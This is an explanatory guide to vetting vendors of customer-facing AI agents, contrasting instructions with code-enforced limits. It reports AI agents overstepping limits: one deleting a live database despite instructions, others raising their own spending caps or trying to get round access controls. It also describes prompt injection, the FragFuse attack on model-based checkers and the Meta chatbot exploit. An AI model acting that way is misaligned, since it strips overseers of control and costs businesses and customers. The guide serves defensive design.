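# Vendor due diligence for customer-facing AI agents: enforced rules, escalation and audit logs

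## What does a buyer get when it buys a customer-facing AI agent?

A customer-facing AI agent is software that talks with a company's customers and acts on their accounts. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only talks, an agent also has tools, which are connections to other software that let it refund an order, rebook a flight or change a delivery address. In its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, lists customer queries and refunds first among the uses of agents.

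A customer-facing AI agent usually involves several companies. The buyer offers it to its customers, the vendor sells it (as Salesforce sells Agentforce and Intercom sells Fin), and a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the language model it uses. Without retraining that model, the buyer and vendor can change the agent's instructions, scripted steps, permissions, limits, filters and the documents it consults. Together these make up the agent's configuration, and a vendor's promise that an agent will follow the buyer's rules is mostly a promise about configuration.

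Take an invented British retailer that sells kitchen appliances online and wants an agent for its support chat. It has three rules:

1. No order receives more than £100 in refunds in total without a person's approval.
2. The agent promises no discount that is not on the price list.
3. Any mention of injury goes to a person within one minute.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a payment above a set amount as a standard example of a step that needs human approval.

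### One refund request, from message to reply

A customer writes that the kettle in order 123 arrived cracked and asks for the £80 back. The vendor's software builds a much longer text around this message. The text starts with instructions that tell the model which company it represents, what tone to take and when to refund. Developers call the standing part of these instructions the system prompt. The software also adds the conversation so far and a description of each tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool descriptions go into the system message. One of the guide's sample tools issues refunds for a lost order.

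Retrieval comes next. The retailer's returns policy, warranty terms and help articles are too long to include every time, so the software searches them for passages about damaged kettles and pastes in the best matches. Some products sort the request before retrieval. Kharrat and van Leuken, product directors for Agentforce, describe a first pass in which the model matches the message to one of several job descriptions, such as order management. Only the instructions and tools for that job go into the next step, so a bad match can leave out the refund instructions.

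The model then produces output, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request to other software such as "refund order 123, £80". By default, the model's output determines whether the agent uses a tool, but developers can force a particular tool or switch tools off.

The model doesn't move money itself. According to Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, the model returns a structured call, and the customer's own code runs the function. So ordinary software sits between the request and the payment. That software can pass the £80 through, or it can look up what order 123 has already received and stop the payment.

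If it passes, the payment system makes the refund and returns a confirmation, the vendor's software adds the confirmation to the text, and the model runs again. The model may produce another tool call, perhaps to check stock for a replacement. The loop continues until the model produces a reply or the software reaches a cap on the number of rounds. The customer then reads that £80 is on its way.

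An AI agent's refund and its message about the refund are separate outputs. Without a check that they match, the agent can send a message confirming a refund that the payment system declined. Agentforce checks that a reply is based on what the tools returned before sending it.

### Who can change what

The retailer buys one product, but people in several companies can alter it.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can change it without telling the others |
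|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The retailer writes its own; the vendor adds more around them | Retailer staff with editing rights; the vendor |
| Documents | The retailer | Whoever edits the returns policy or a help article |
| Model | The developer trains it; the vendor offers a choice or picks one | The developer, by updating it; the vendor, by changing its settings |
| Code that runs tool calls | The vendor or the retailer's engineers | Whichever of them maintains it |
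| Payment system | The retailer and its payment provider | The retailer's finance or IT staff; the provider |
| Reply | The vendor's software sends it, after any filter | The vendor; the retailer, where it can set filters |

Some of these changes start inside the retailer. For example, someone in marketing might add a line telling the agent to be generous with unhappy customers, without telling the vendor or finance. According to Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained*, a person needs the "can manage workspace data" permission to create a procedure for Fin, so the retailer would benefit from knowing how many of its staff have it.

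Other changes come from the model provider. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a research paper on planning with language models, lists unannounced model updates among the reasons why identical requests to a commercial model can return different results. Its remedy is to use a fixed model version where the provider offers one. A buyer may not have that option. In Agentforce, the person building an agent can choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, but Salesforce sets the configuration of the model that selects actions, and the builder cannot change it.

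IMDA warns more generally that agents from outside suppliers are hard to observe, and that a buyer may struggle to find out what information they rely on or how they store data. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore built its own report-writing agent and made the development team responsible for watching for model changes and managing updates, so that users did not have to. The retailer has no such team, so it needs the vendor to do that work and to tell it when something changes.

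### Why the same request can end differently

Even if nobody changes the agent, two customers with the same cracked kettle can get different treatment, mainly because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At zero, it always takes the most probable one, which should make the output repeatable.

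Setting a language model's temperature to zero should in theory make it give the same answer to the same question every time, but in practice its answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending an open model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

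The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions slightly affects the total. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two candidate words are almost tied, the small difference in totals can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. So a customer's reply can depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software finished in 26. Buyers of a finished agent rarely get to choose between speed and consistency. They may not be able to set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test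 Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set one.

Differences in what an agent does matter more than differences in its wording, which are mostly harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured both by running six models on 19 office tasks with simulated tools, ten times per task, for a total of 1,140 runs. To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer list and subtracted the result from one. If one run looks up the order, checks the policy and refunds, while another skips the policy check, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all tasks was 0.87. Two runs had an average of 0.69 of their arguments in common, counted as matching name-and-value pairs (an argument is a detail inside a call, such as an order number or an amount).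 The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Yagubyan found that varying tool sequences predicted failure, but varying arguments did not. Tasks with consistent sequences were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. I would not apply the finding about arguments to refunds. Two refund calls that agree on order number and amount but give the reason as "cracked" in one and "damaged" in the other score 0.5, because they share two of four distinct argument-value pairs. Two calls that agree on order number and reason but refund £80 in one and £120 in the other also score 0.5. His tasks were ones such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings, where a different search phrase does no harm, and the models are now old.

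A demonstration in which the agent declines a £130 refund shows the retailer only that it declined once. Even a model that always responds the same way to the same wording can break the rule every time a customer phrases the request a certain way.

### What "the agent has a rule" can mean

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, surveyed how people who build AI systems use the word "policy" and found that security engineers, application developers and AI researchers mean quite different things by it. Business rules, such as who may change a flight for free, often sit in the model's instructions or in application code. "Rule" has the same trouble. A salesperson could truthfully tell the retailer that the agent "has a £100 rule" in any of these cases:

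- The instructions contain a sentence telling the model not to refund more than £100 on an order without approval.
- The returns policy contains that sentence, and the model sees it only when the search retrieves the right passage. This is a common arrangement: Kharrat and van Leuken advise builders to keep policies in knowledge articles and out of the instructions.
- A scripted step sends the conversation down a fixed branch when the amount passes £100. Intercom's *Announcing major updates to Procedures and Simulations* advertises such steps for Fin, with refund approval as the example.
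- A filter inspects what the model proposes and blocks some of it. For free text the filter is often a classifier, a second model that labels messages as allowed or not and makes mistakes of its own.
- The payment system refuses any refund from the agent's account that would take an order past £100.

An enforced rule holds even when the model's output is wrong, because software outside the model stops the forbidden action, as with the refusal in the payment system. A trained tendency may not hold, because training and instructions make good behaviour likely but nothing outside the model compels it. The sentence in the instructions and the one in the returns policy both rely on a trained tendency. Scripted steps and filters can be either enforced rules or trained tendencies, depending on how the vendor built them.

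### Actions and statements

A refund has to go through a tool call that includes the amount, so software can check that amount against a limit. But the model can make a promise without calling a tool. If it writes that a customer will get 20% off her next order, she receives that promise as soon as the text appears on her screen, even if the retailer's systems contain no such discount. Companies can end up paying for such statements, as Air Canada did in 2024 after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare.

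Rule 1 concerns an action, and the words "in total" make it harder to enforce. Two £60 refunds on the same order would each pass a limit of £100 per refund but together break the rule, so some part of the system has to keep a running total for each order.

Rule 2 concerns what the agent says. The retailer could withhold the tool that creates discount codes, which would stop the agent from issuing a code but not from promising one.

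Rule 3 combines elements of each. Something must first recognise that a customer is describing an injury, even if she writes only that the kettle "got" her wrist. Then something must transfer the conversation to a person within a time limit, and someone must be free to take it.

The CMA makes a similar distinction in its worked examples. For refund requests, it wants businesses to check that the agent's decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. For customer queries, it wants accurate answers about prices, products and rights. Statements are harder to test, and Yagubyan recommends that tests check tool calls and ignore the wording of replies, which varies too much. That approach is sensible for Rule 1 but would miss every breach of Rule 2.

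### What the retailer wants to see

Under UK consumer law, the retailer is responsible for all of this. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it. A breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Vendors seldom offer to share that risk. They are usually unwilling to guarantee the accuracy of an agent's outputs or conduct, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles.

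So before it signs, the retailer wants the vendor to show that the rules hold for awkward customers as well as for the polite one in the demonstration. It also wants to see that hard cases reach people through escalation, the transfer of a conversation or a decision from the agent to a person. Finally, it wants proof of both in an audit log, a record from which someone who was not there can later establish what the agent did, under which rule and on what information. If order 123 turns out to have received £140 in refunds, the log should show each refund that made up the sum and the name of whoever approved going past £100.

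## What makes a rule enforced rather than merely followed?

A vendor can implement the retailer's £100 limit in seven ways, but only some make it an enforced rule, meaning one that holds whatever the model outputs. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanism | What decides | Can a customer talk it round? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's learned habits | Yes | Nothing; it makes good behaviour likelier |
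| Instructions | The same model, after reading a sentence | Yes | Nothing |
| Second model as judge | Another model that reads the proposal | Yes, though the trick has to work on both models | Nothing; it catches some errors |
| Classifier | A model trained to apply one label, and a threshold | Sometimes, through unusual wording | An error rate that someone can measure |
| Scripted step | Ordinary code, once the script has started | Not inside the script, but often at its entrance | The order of the steps inside the script |
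| Check on each tool call | Ordinary code that compares the call with a rule | No, but false facts can defeat it | No forbidden call gets past that point |
| Permission in the buyer's own system | The retailer's payment system | No, but false facts can defeat it | No forbidden refund leaves the agent's account, even if the vendor's software fails |

### Mechanisms that rely on a model

Training gives a model general habits, such as caution with money, and these differ from one model to the next. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested whether agents spend money sensibly. When agents were billed a second time for data they already owned, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine bills, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine. On 26 tasks in which someone tried to cheat the agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed every one and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Those agents were buying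 things, not refunding customers, so the figures don't transfer to the retailer, but its agent's behavior will probably also vary with the model. If the vendor switches to a cheaper model from the same family, the agent may start treating repeat refund claims differently, even though its instructions haven't changed.

In its instructions, the retailer can state its own figure of £100, which no developer's training contains. But the model receives the rule and the customer's messages as one long text, and both influence the output. A customer can write that a manager has already agreed to £130. Someone can also plant text in a document or message so that the model treats it as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Baracaldo gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite instructions to make no changes. The next section covers measurements of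 how often current models fail to follow instructions.

A vendor can add a second model as a judge. The software sends the judge the proposed refund or reply to check against the rules. A judge can handle questions that ordinary code can't, such as whether a friendly sentence amounts to a promise. But the judge also works from text, and an attacker can write text to target it. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and scatters them among harmless material in an agent's long-term memory. It got past GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three research systems that use models to check agents. She also advises against using a model to guard itself, since the weakness that produced the bad action is still there when the model reviews it. Showing the judge only the proposed call and the order record helps, because it keeps the customer's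 story from reaching the judge.

A classifier does a narrower job than a judge. Its makers train it on labelled examples to produce one score, such as the likelihood that a message describes an injury, and the software acts when the score passes a threshold. A customer can't persuade the classifier to change its score, though odd wording can keep the score below the threshold. Its advantage over a judge is that the vendor can count its misses and false alarms on a fixed set of messages and show the retailer both numbers. Which of the two is better is debatable, because a large model may understand that a kettle that "got" someone's wrist caused an injury when a small classifier does not.

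### Mechanisms that rely on ordinary code

Once a conversation enters a scripted step, ordinary code reliably sends any refund over £100 for approval. The weak points are how the conversation enters the script and where the refund amount comes from. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for steering conversations, illustrates the first weakness. Developers write the permitted conversation flows in a formal language, but Baracaldo explains that the software picks a flow by measuring how similar the customer's request is to the stored ones, then prompts a model to follow it. She therefore considers the result subject to chance. A customer who starts by asking about descaling and then drifts into a refund might never enter the refund script. A later section covers how well such scripts work in products like Agentforce.

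A check between the model and its tools works however the conversation goes, because it inspects every tool call. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells such a check as part of AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. Developers write the rules in Cedar, a language for stating who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user called John issue refunds, and only below $500. The software denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. The check doesn't consider the customer's messages, so pleading and clever phrasing don't change its decision.

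The retailer can also put the limit in its own payment system. Payment companies already enforce some limits of this kind. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a refund request returns an error if it exceeds what is left of the original charge after any earlier partial refunds. The limit applies whether an agent, an employee or a faulty script sent the request. This mechanism ranks highest because requests reach it after passing through everything the vendor supplies, so the limit still applies if the vendor changes the model or its gateway has a bug.

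However, Stripe's built-in limit would let the agent refund the full £300 on a £300 order, so it doesn't enforce Rule 1. The retailer has to add the £100 limit itself, most simply in its own small refund service between the agent and Stripe.

### Interception, decision and rules

Baracaldo argues that most of what agents need already exists in access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what. The usual design has three parts: a *policy enforcement point* intercepts the action, a *policy decision point* determines whether the rules allow it, and a *policy information point*, in her description, stores the rules.

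Suppose the model requests an £80 refund on order 123. The enforcement point stops the request before it reaches the payment system and passes the details to the decision point. The decision point fetches the refund rules, compares the request with them and returns "grant" or "deny". The enforcement point then lets the request through or blocks it, without further input from the model.

Because the parts are separate, finance can lower the limit to £80 by changing one stored rule, and the vendor can improve the agent without touching the limit. Engineers can also check that the interceptor covers every path, because it does so little. The Linux operating system has long worked this way. Its developers placed hooks, which are calls to outside code, at the security-critical points of the system's core, so administrators can plug in different security modules without altering the core.

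AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the same pattern, in which a gateway intercepts the agent's requests and a separate policy engine evaluates them against rules kept outside the agent's code. AWS promises "deterministic enforcement", which means that the same request under the same rules always gets the same decision. A buyer should ask which part of the system is deterministic, because that part can depend on another that isn't.

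For example, Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a gateway that blocks violent content. The gateway gets a confidence score from a classifier and applies a fixed rule to it, so the same score always gets the same result. But whether a violent message gets a high score depends on the classifier. Conseca, a research system that Baracaldo mentions, also enforces its rules deterministically, but a language model writes new rules for each situation. Either system could truthfully be labelled "deterministic enforcement".

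The design works best for prohibitions, but Rule 3 is an *obligation*, the security term for something that must happen, often within a set time. Blocking a request can't bring a person into the chat. In the traditional design, the decision point can return an obligation along with its answer, and the enforcement point has to carry it out but may lack the permissions to do so. For the retailer, software can guarantee that an injury alert reaches the staff queue once something has recognised the injury, but not that anyone is free to answer.

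### Matching the mechanism to the rule

Baracaldo's framework sorts rules along two scales. The first, from *strict* to *fuzzy*, describes how precisely a rule is defined. The second, from *soft* to *hard*, describes how firmly a mechanism enforces it. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones depend on a model and come with none.

| | Soft mechanism | Hard mechanism |
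|---|---|---|
| **Strict rule** | The £100 limit as a sentence in the instructions: avoid | The £100 limit in code: use this |
| **Fuzzy rule** | A classifier for hateful speech: the best available | Rarely possible |

Her examples show the difference. A list of forbidden words is strict, and a simple search enforces it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained model. "Don't be sycophantic", which means the model shouldn't flatter users or agree just to please them, is even fuzzier. Researchers haven't settled what counts as sycophancy, and no deterministic method prevents it.

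Baracaldo warns most strongly against strict rules with soft enforcement. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because the developer is in effect asking the model nicely. It tempts people because they can type any rule into the prompt and see it work, or seem to work, in a demonstration. She objects that models go wrong under ordinary conditions as well as under attack. In one study she cites, 64.7% of agent runs with a harmless fault, such as a missing file, led to dangerous actions, including attempts to get round access controls. Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and she still counts a well-trained model with a careful prompt as one layer of protection.

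A test of 80 tasks is too small to rule out rare failures, so it can't establish that a model is reliable enough to do without extra code. *Agent Money Benchmark* offers some support for vendors who say the best models now make too few mistakes to justify that code. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none made a payment or budget error. But if a model makes such an error with probability *p* on each task, independently, its chance of getting through 80 tasks without one is (1 − *p*)^80, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3.7%. The results are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 3.7%, or 370 bad refunds in 10,000 requests. The real rate may be far lower, but 80 tasks are too few to show it.

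The benchmark's failures also support enforcing rules in code. Models fell for a scam 141 times, and 112 of those cases involved a repeat charge or a price above the listed one. Comparing the request with past receipts and the price list would catch both, and the benchmark recommends doing this before payment.

The retailer still has reason to keep the £100 sentence in the instructions, and Baracaldo does not object to instructions as guidance. If only the payment code contained the limit, the agent might promise a customer £130, and the code would then block the refund. The sentence helps prevent that promise, and the code enforces the limit if the agent makes it anyway.

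The other two rules are harder to place. Rule 2 is half strict because the price list is exact but a promise can take many forms. For such cases, Baracaldo describes a middle region in which developers break a complicated instruction into small steps and check each one. For Rule 2, a model could pick out any discount in a draft reply, and ordinary code could compare it with the price list. The comparison would be strict, but the model could still miss a discount. Her example of a tool for this approach is Mellea, made by her employer, IBM.

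Rule 3 shows that strictness is partly a choice, which is not apparent from the two scales. The retailer could replace "any mention of injury" with a list of words such as "burn", "blood" and "hospital". Code would enforce that version perfectly, but it would miss the woman who said her kettle "got" her wrist. Moving a rule towards the strict end can make it enforceable by changing what it covers. For Rule 3, it is probably sensible to use a word list for the obvious cases and a classifier for the rest.

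### Rule 1 in a few lines of code

Rule 1 is strict, so it belongs in code. An engineer in a hurry might write this:

```
when the agent requests refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 100: pay
    else: hold and ask a person
```

This version allows two £60 refunds on the same order. Each is under £100, so the code pays both, and the customer receives £120 without approval. In general, a cap of *c* on each call allows *n* calls to pay out up to *n* × *c*, so the total is limited only by how many times the customer asks.

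The sample rule from AWS compares the amount in the current request with $500. AWS notes that each Cedar rule depends only on who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and the details attached to the request. The rule therefore can't account for earlier refunds unless other software looks them up and attaches them. AWS provides a place for such software. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), developers can add their own code to run before or after each tool call.

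A version that enforces Rule 1 needs the order's running total:

```
when the agent requests refund(order, amount):
    lock(order)
    total = refunds paid or pending on order, from the payment system
    if total + amount <= 100: pay
    else if a person approved this order and this amount,
            and nobody has used that approval yet: pay
    else: hold and ask a person
    unlock(order)
```

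The first £60 request brings the total to £60, and the code pays it. The second would bring the total to £120, so the code holds it for a person.

The lock makes simultaneous requests on the same order run one at a time. Without it, two requests could each read a total of £0 before the other's refund was paid, and both would be allowed. Pending refunds count toward the total because a refund can take days to appear as paid. The approval has to name the order and the amount and work only once. Otherwise, a supervisor who approved one £120 refund would have lifted the limit permanently.

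### Four conditions for a guarantee

Even the corrected code guarantees Rule 1 only if certain conditions outside the code are met. A vendor that claims enforcement should be able to show that each one is met.

1. Every route to the action passes the check.
2. The facts that the check uses are true and don't come from the model.
3. The written rule matches what the buyer meant.
4. The agent can't change the limit or approve its own request.

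Routes around a check are easy to overlook. AWS's policy engine covers only requests that pass through its gateway. If the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, or a password for the retailer's Stripe account, money can leave unchecked. The safest arrangement gives the agent no tool or credential that would let it bypass the check. Fireblocks, which provides software for handling digital currency, describes such an arrangement in *x402 agent spending controls*. The agent never holds the private keys that authorise a payment. It has to ask Fireblocks to sign each one, and the spending limits, budgets and approvals are all on Fireblocks' side. This is the company's account of its own product, but a buyer can check such a claim by asking for a list of every credential the agent holds.

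A refund demonstration may also run with protections switched off, and a retailer watching it would see no difference. To keep its policy engine tutorial simple, AWS disables the check on who may call the gateway and tells developers to turn it on for real use.

The condition about facts needs care because the model supplies part of the request. The model can safely supply the amount, since the payment system will pay the same number that the check compared with the limit, but it can't safely supply the running total. If the refund tool has an "already refunded" field that the model fills in, the model might enter zero because the customer said this was her first refund. An "approved by" field has the same flaw. In the AWS example, the name John comes from the login token that accompanies the request, so typing "I am John" into the chat has no effect.

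AWS's own documentation sets the refund limit at "$500 or less" in the text, but its code permits only amounts below 500, so the software would deny a refund of exactly $500 that the stated rule allows. For the retailer, the equivalent mistake would send every refund of exactly £100 to a person, which is annoying but harmless, whereas a mistake in the other direction would cost money.

Such slips can still happen when software helps write the rules. AWS lets staff describe a rule in plain English, then turns the description into Cedar code and checks it for certain faults, such as rules that are too permissive or that no request could satisfy. Someone who knows the business still has to confirm that the code matches the intended rule. They can start with a quick test of £99.99, £100 and £100.01. They should also check whether the rule itself covers enough, because Rule 1, as the retailer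 has worded it, allows a customer with five orders to collect £500 without anyone's approval.

The last condition matters because agents sometimes remove obstacles to their task. In *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run when they could reach the channel meant for human approval. So the retailer should store the limit and the approvals where the agent's account has no write permission, and approvers should confirm through a system the agent can't access.

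### Meta's account recovery tool

Meta's AI support assistant failed on one of these conditions in the spring of 2026. In March, Meta had announced that AI support would reach all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Outsiders then used the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to affected users, dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. Press reports named the dormant Obama White House account, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official among the victims.

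When someone asked for a password reset link, the system did not reliably compare the email address they gave with the one on the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool "worked properly" and attributes the failure to "a bug in a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system sent links to addresses with no connection to the account instead of rejecting the requests.

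Security experts who spoke to Reuters instead described the case as prompt injection, in which attackers persuaded a chatbot to reset credentials (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, 2026). Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift called it a failure of architecture, in which Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

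The two explanations place the fault differently, but the same fix would address both. If ordinary code had compared the two addresses correctly, no link would have gone to a stranger, regardless of what the attacker wrote or the model produced. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* suggests a stronger check for steps like this, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address or a device the owner has already verified. Meta said it would repair the comparison before bringing the tool back.

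If Meta's explanation is right, the case also shows a limit of Baracaldo's framework. "Send reset links only to the address on file" is a strict rule, and Meta relied on code to enforce it. Baracaldo recommends that combination, but it failed because the code was wrong. Her two scales measure whether a mechanism can enforce a rule firmly, but not whether anyone has tested it.

Several details remain in dispute:

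- **Two-factor authentication.** This is a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Meta's letter says the attackers could enter only accounts without it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites security researchers who said that accounts with it fell too, and The Decoder also reports that the attackers bypassed it.
- **The number of accounts.** Meta calls its count an upper bound, since some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. This Week in Security reported the same figure as "at least" 20,225.
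- **The start.** Engadget and The Decoder both report that Telegram users were discussing the method in March, weeks before the date in Meta's filings.
- **The end.** According to The Decoder, Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May. Meta says that it discovered the problem on 31 May and switched the tool off the same day. On 1 June its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on X: "This issue has been resolved and we are securing impacted accounts."

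Meta's filings deserve more weight than the early reports on the number of accounts, because Meta has the server records and the reports relied largely on screenshots and chat groups. But Meta has an interest in a low figure, and its count leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication. If the researchers are right about those accounts, the true number could be higher than 20,225.

An ordinary demonstration would not have revealed the fault, because an honest customer gives the address already on the account. The retailer's agent can change account details too, so during a trial someone should ask it to send a reset link to an address the retailer has no record of.

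## How reliably do agents follow rules that exist only in their instructions?

Suppose the £100 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the retailer's payment system doesn't enforce it. The agent will usually follow it, because developers train their models to put a company's instructions ahead of its customers' requests. How often it fails depends on the model, how hard the customer pushes and how many other rules apply at the same time.

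### How developers train a model to rank instructions

Markers in the text that a model reads label each part with its source. OpenAI trains its models to give the highest priority to system messages, which carry OpenAI's own rules, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user and, last, whatever the tools return. *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, calls this ranking the "chain of command".

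OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the idea with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model not to give away answers, and the student asks for just the answer, "pretty please". A well-trained model offers a hint instead. The retailer's and the vendor's instructions normally have developer-level priority, which is higher than that of anything a customer types.

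Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a process of elimination. Start with every reply the model could produce, keep those that the highest source accepts, then move down the list. If a source's instructions would leave no replies at all, ignore them. With *C*ᵢ for the replies that source *i* accepts and *B*ᵢ for those still allowed after it:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply satisfies both; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

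If the developer's message caps refunds at £100, the model should still answer in French when a customer asks, because that doesn't conflict with the cap. It should ignore a demand for a £130 refund, because no reply can satisfy both the demand and the cap.

The ranking doesn't settle some of the conflicts the retailer is likely to face. If finance writes the £100 limit and marketing adds "be generous with unhappy customers", both instructions are at the developer level, so neither outranks the other. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on who controls these levels, the companies that write the instructions often can't see all of one another's rules, which makes such conflicts harder to spot. A returns policy that the model retrieves through a search tool ranks lowest, below the customer, unless the developer's message tells the model to obey it.

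A customer can also make a claim instead of giving an order. Rule 1 allows larger refunds with approval, so a customer who writes that a manager approved £130 yesterday isn't contradicting it, and a ranking of sources doesn't show whether her claim is true. Models may be especially weak at handling such claims. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises a 2025 study, *Control Illusion*, which found that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the official ranking.

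Stating the ranking in the prompt helps little, according to another study in the same summary, so developers train models to follow it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small, artificial conflicts between instructions.

Each exercise pairs a rule from a high-ranking source, such as "never reveal the PIN", with a blank space for a message from a lower-ranking one. A second model, the attacker, writes the message, tests it on the model in training and revises it if the rule holds. The model in training then produces several replies to the final version, and a short program scores each by whether it obeys the rule. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The rules are deliberately simple, because a model that fails a hard task learns nothing about priorities. Some exercises contain requests that only look forbidden, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything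 that mentions a password.

The program that scores the replies runs only during training, not in the retailer's chat, so the agent's rule-following is still a trained tendency.

The improvement can still be large. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way, and its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score against human attackers who adapted their approach rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's released models still depart from its rulebook, partly because no training process can cover every situation, and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

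### How τ-bench tests customer service agents

*τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers test customer-service agents at an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline and check what the agents did. A language model plays the customer, following a script the agent cannot see. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent has a policy manual in its instructions and tools that read and change a database. One of the shop's rules is that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

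When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct outcome. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, however the conversation went.

A company with many customers needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts:

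pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With six successes in eight attempts and *k* = 4, that gives 15/70, or about 21%.

A vendor that quotes only an average success rate leaves out how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose the retailer tests the agent on two tasks. The agent always handles a simple cracked-kettle case correctly, but it succeeds only half the time when the order has already had a partial refund. Its average success rate is 75%. The chance of four successes in a row is 100% on the first task and 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, on the second, so pass^4, the average of the two, is about 53%. An agent that succeeded 75% of the time on both tasks would have the same average success rate but a pass^4 of 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

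These scores measure how often agents complete tasks, not how often they break rules. An agent that refuses a refund the policy allows fails the task without exceeding any limit, and so does one that forgets to mention a figure. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might also break the policy and still pass, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, because the database ends up correct. τ-bench also mixes the two kinds of rule from the previous section. Its tools reject a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, while the model has to work out baggage allowances itself. To measure compliance with Rule 1, the retailer would have to count the refunds that took an order past £100 without approval.

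In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on one attempt, and about 25% of the shop tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8). Those results are out of date, since Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, now reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks on one attempt.

Errors in the test caused some of the airline failures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, because the others had faults in their grading or wording. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The most accurate agent on the cleaned set scored 83.1%.

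### When the rules are spread across hundreds of documents

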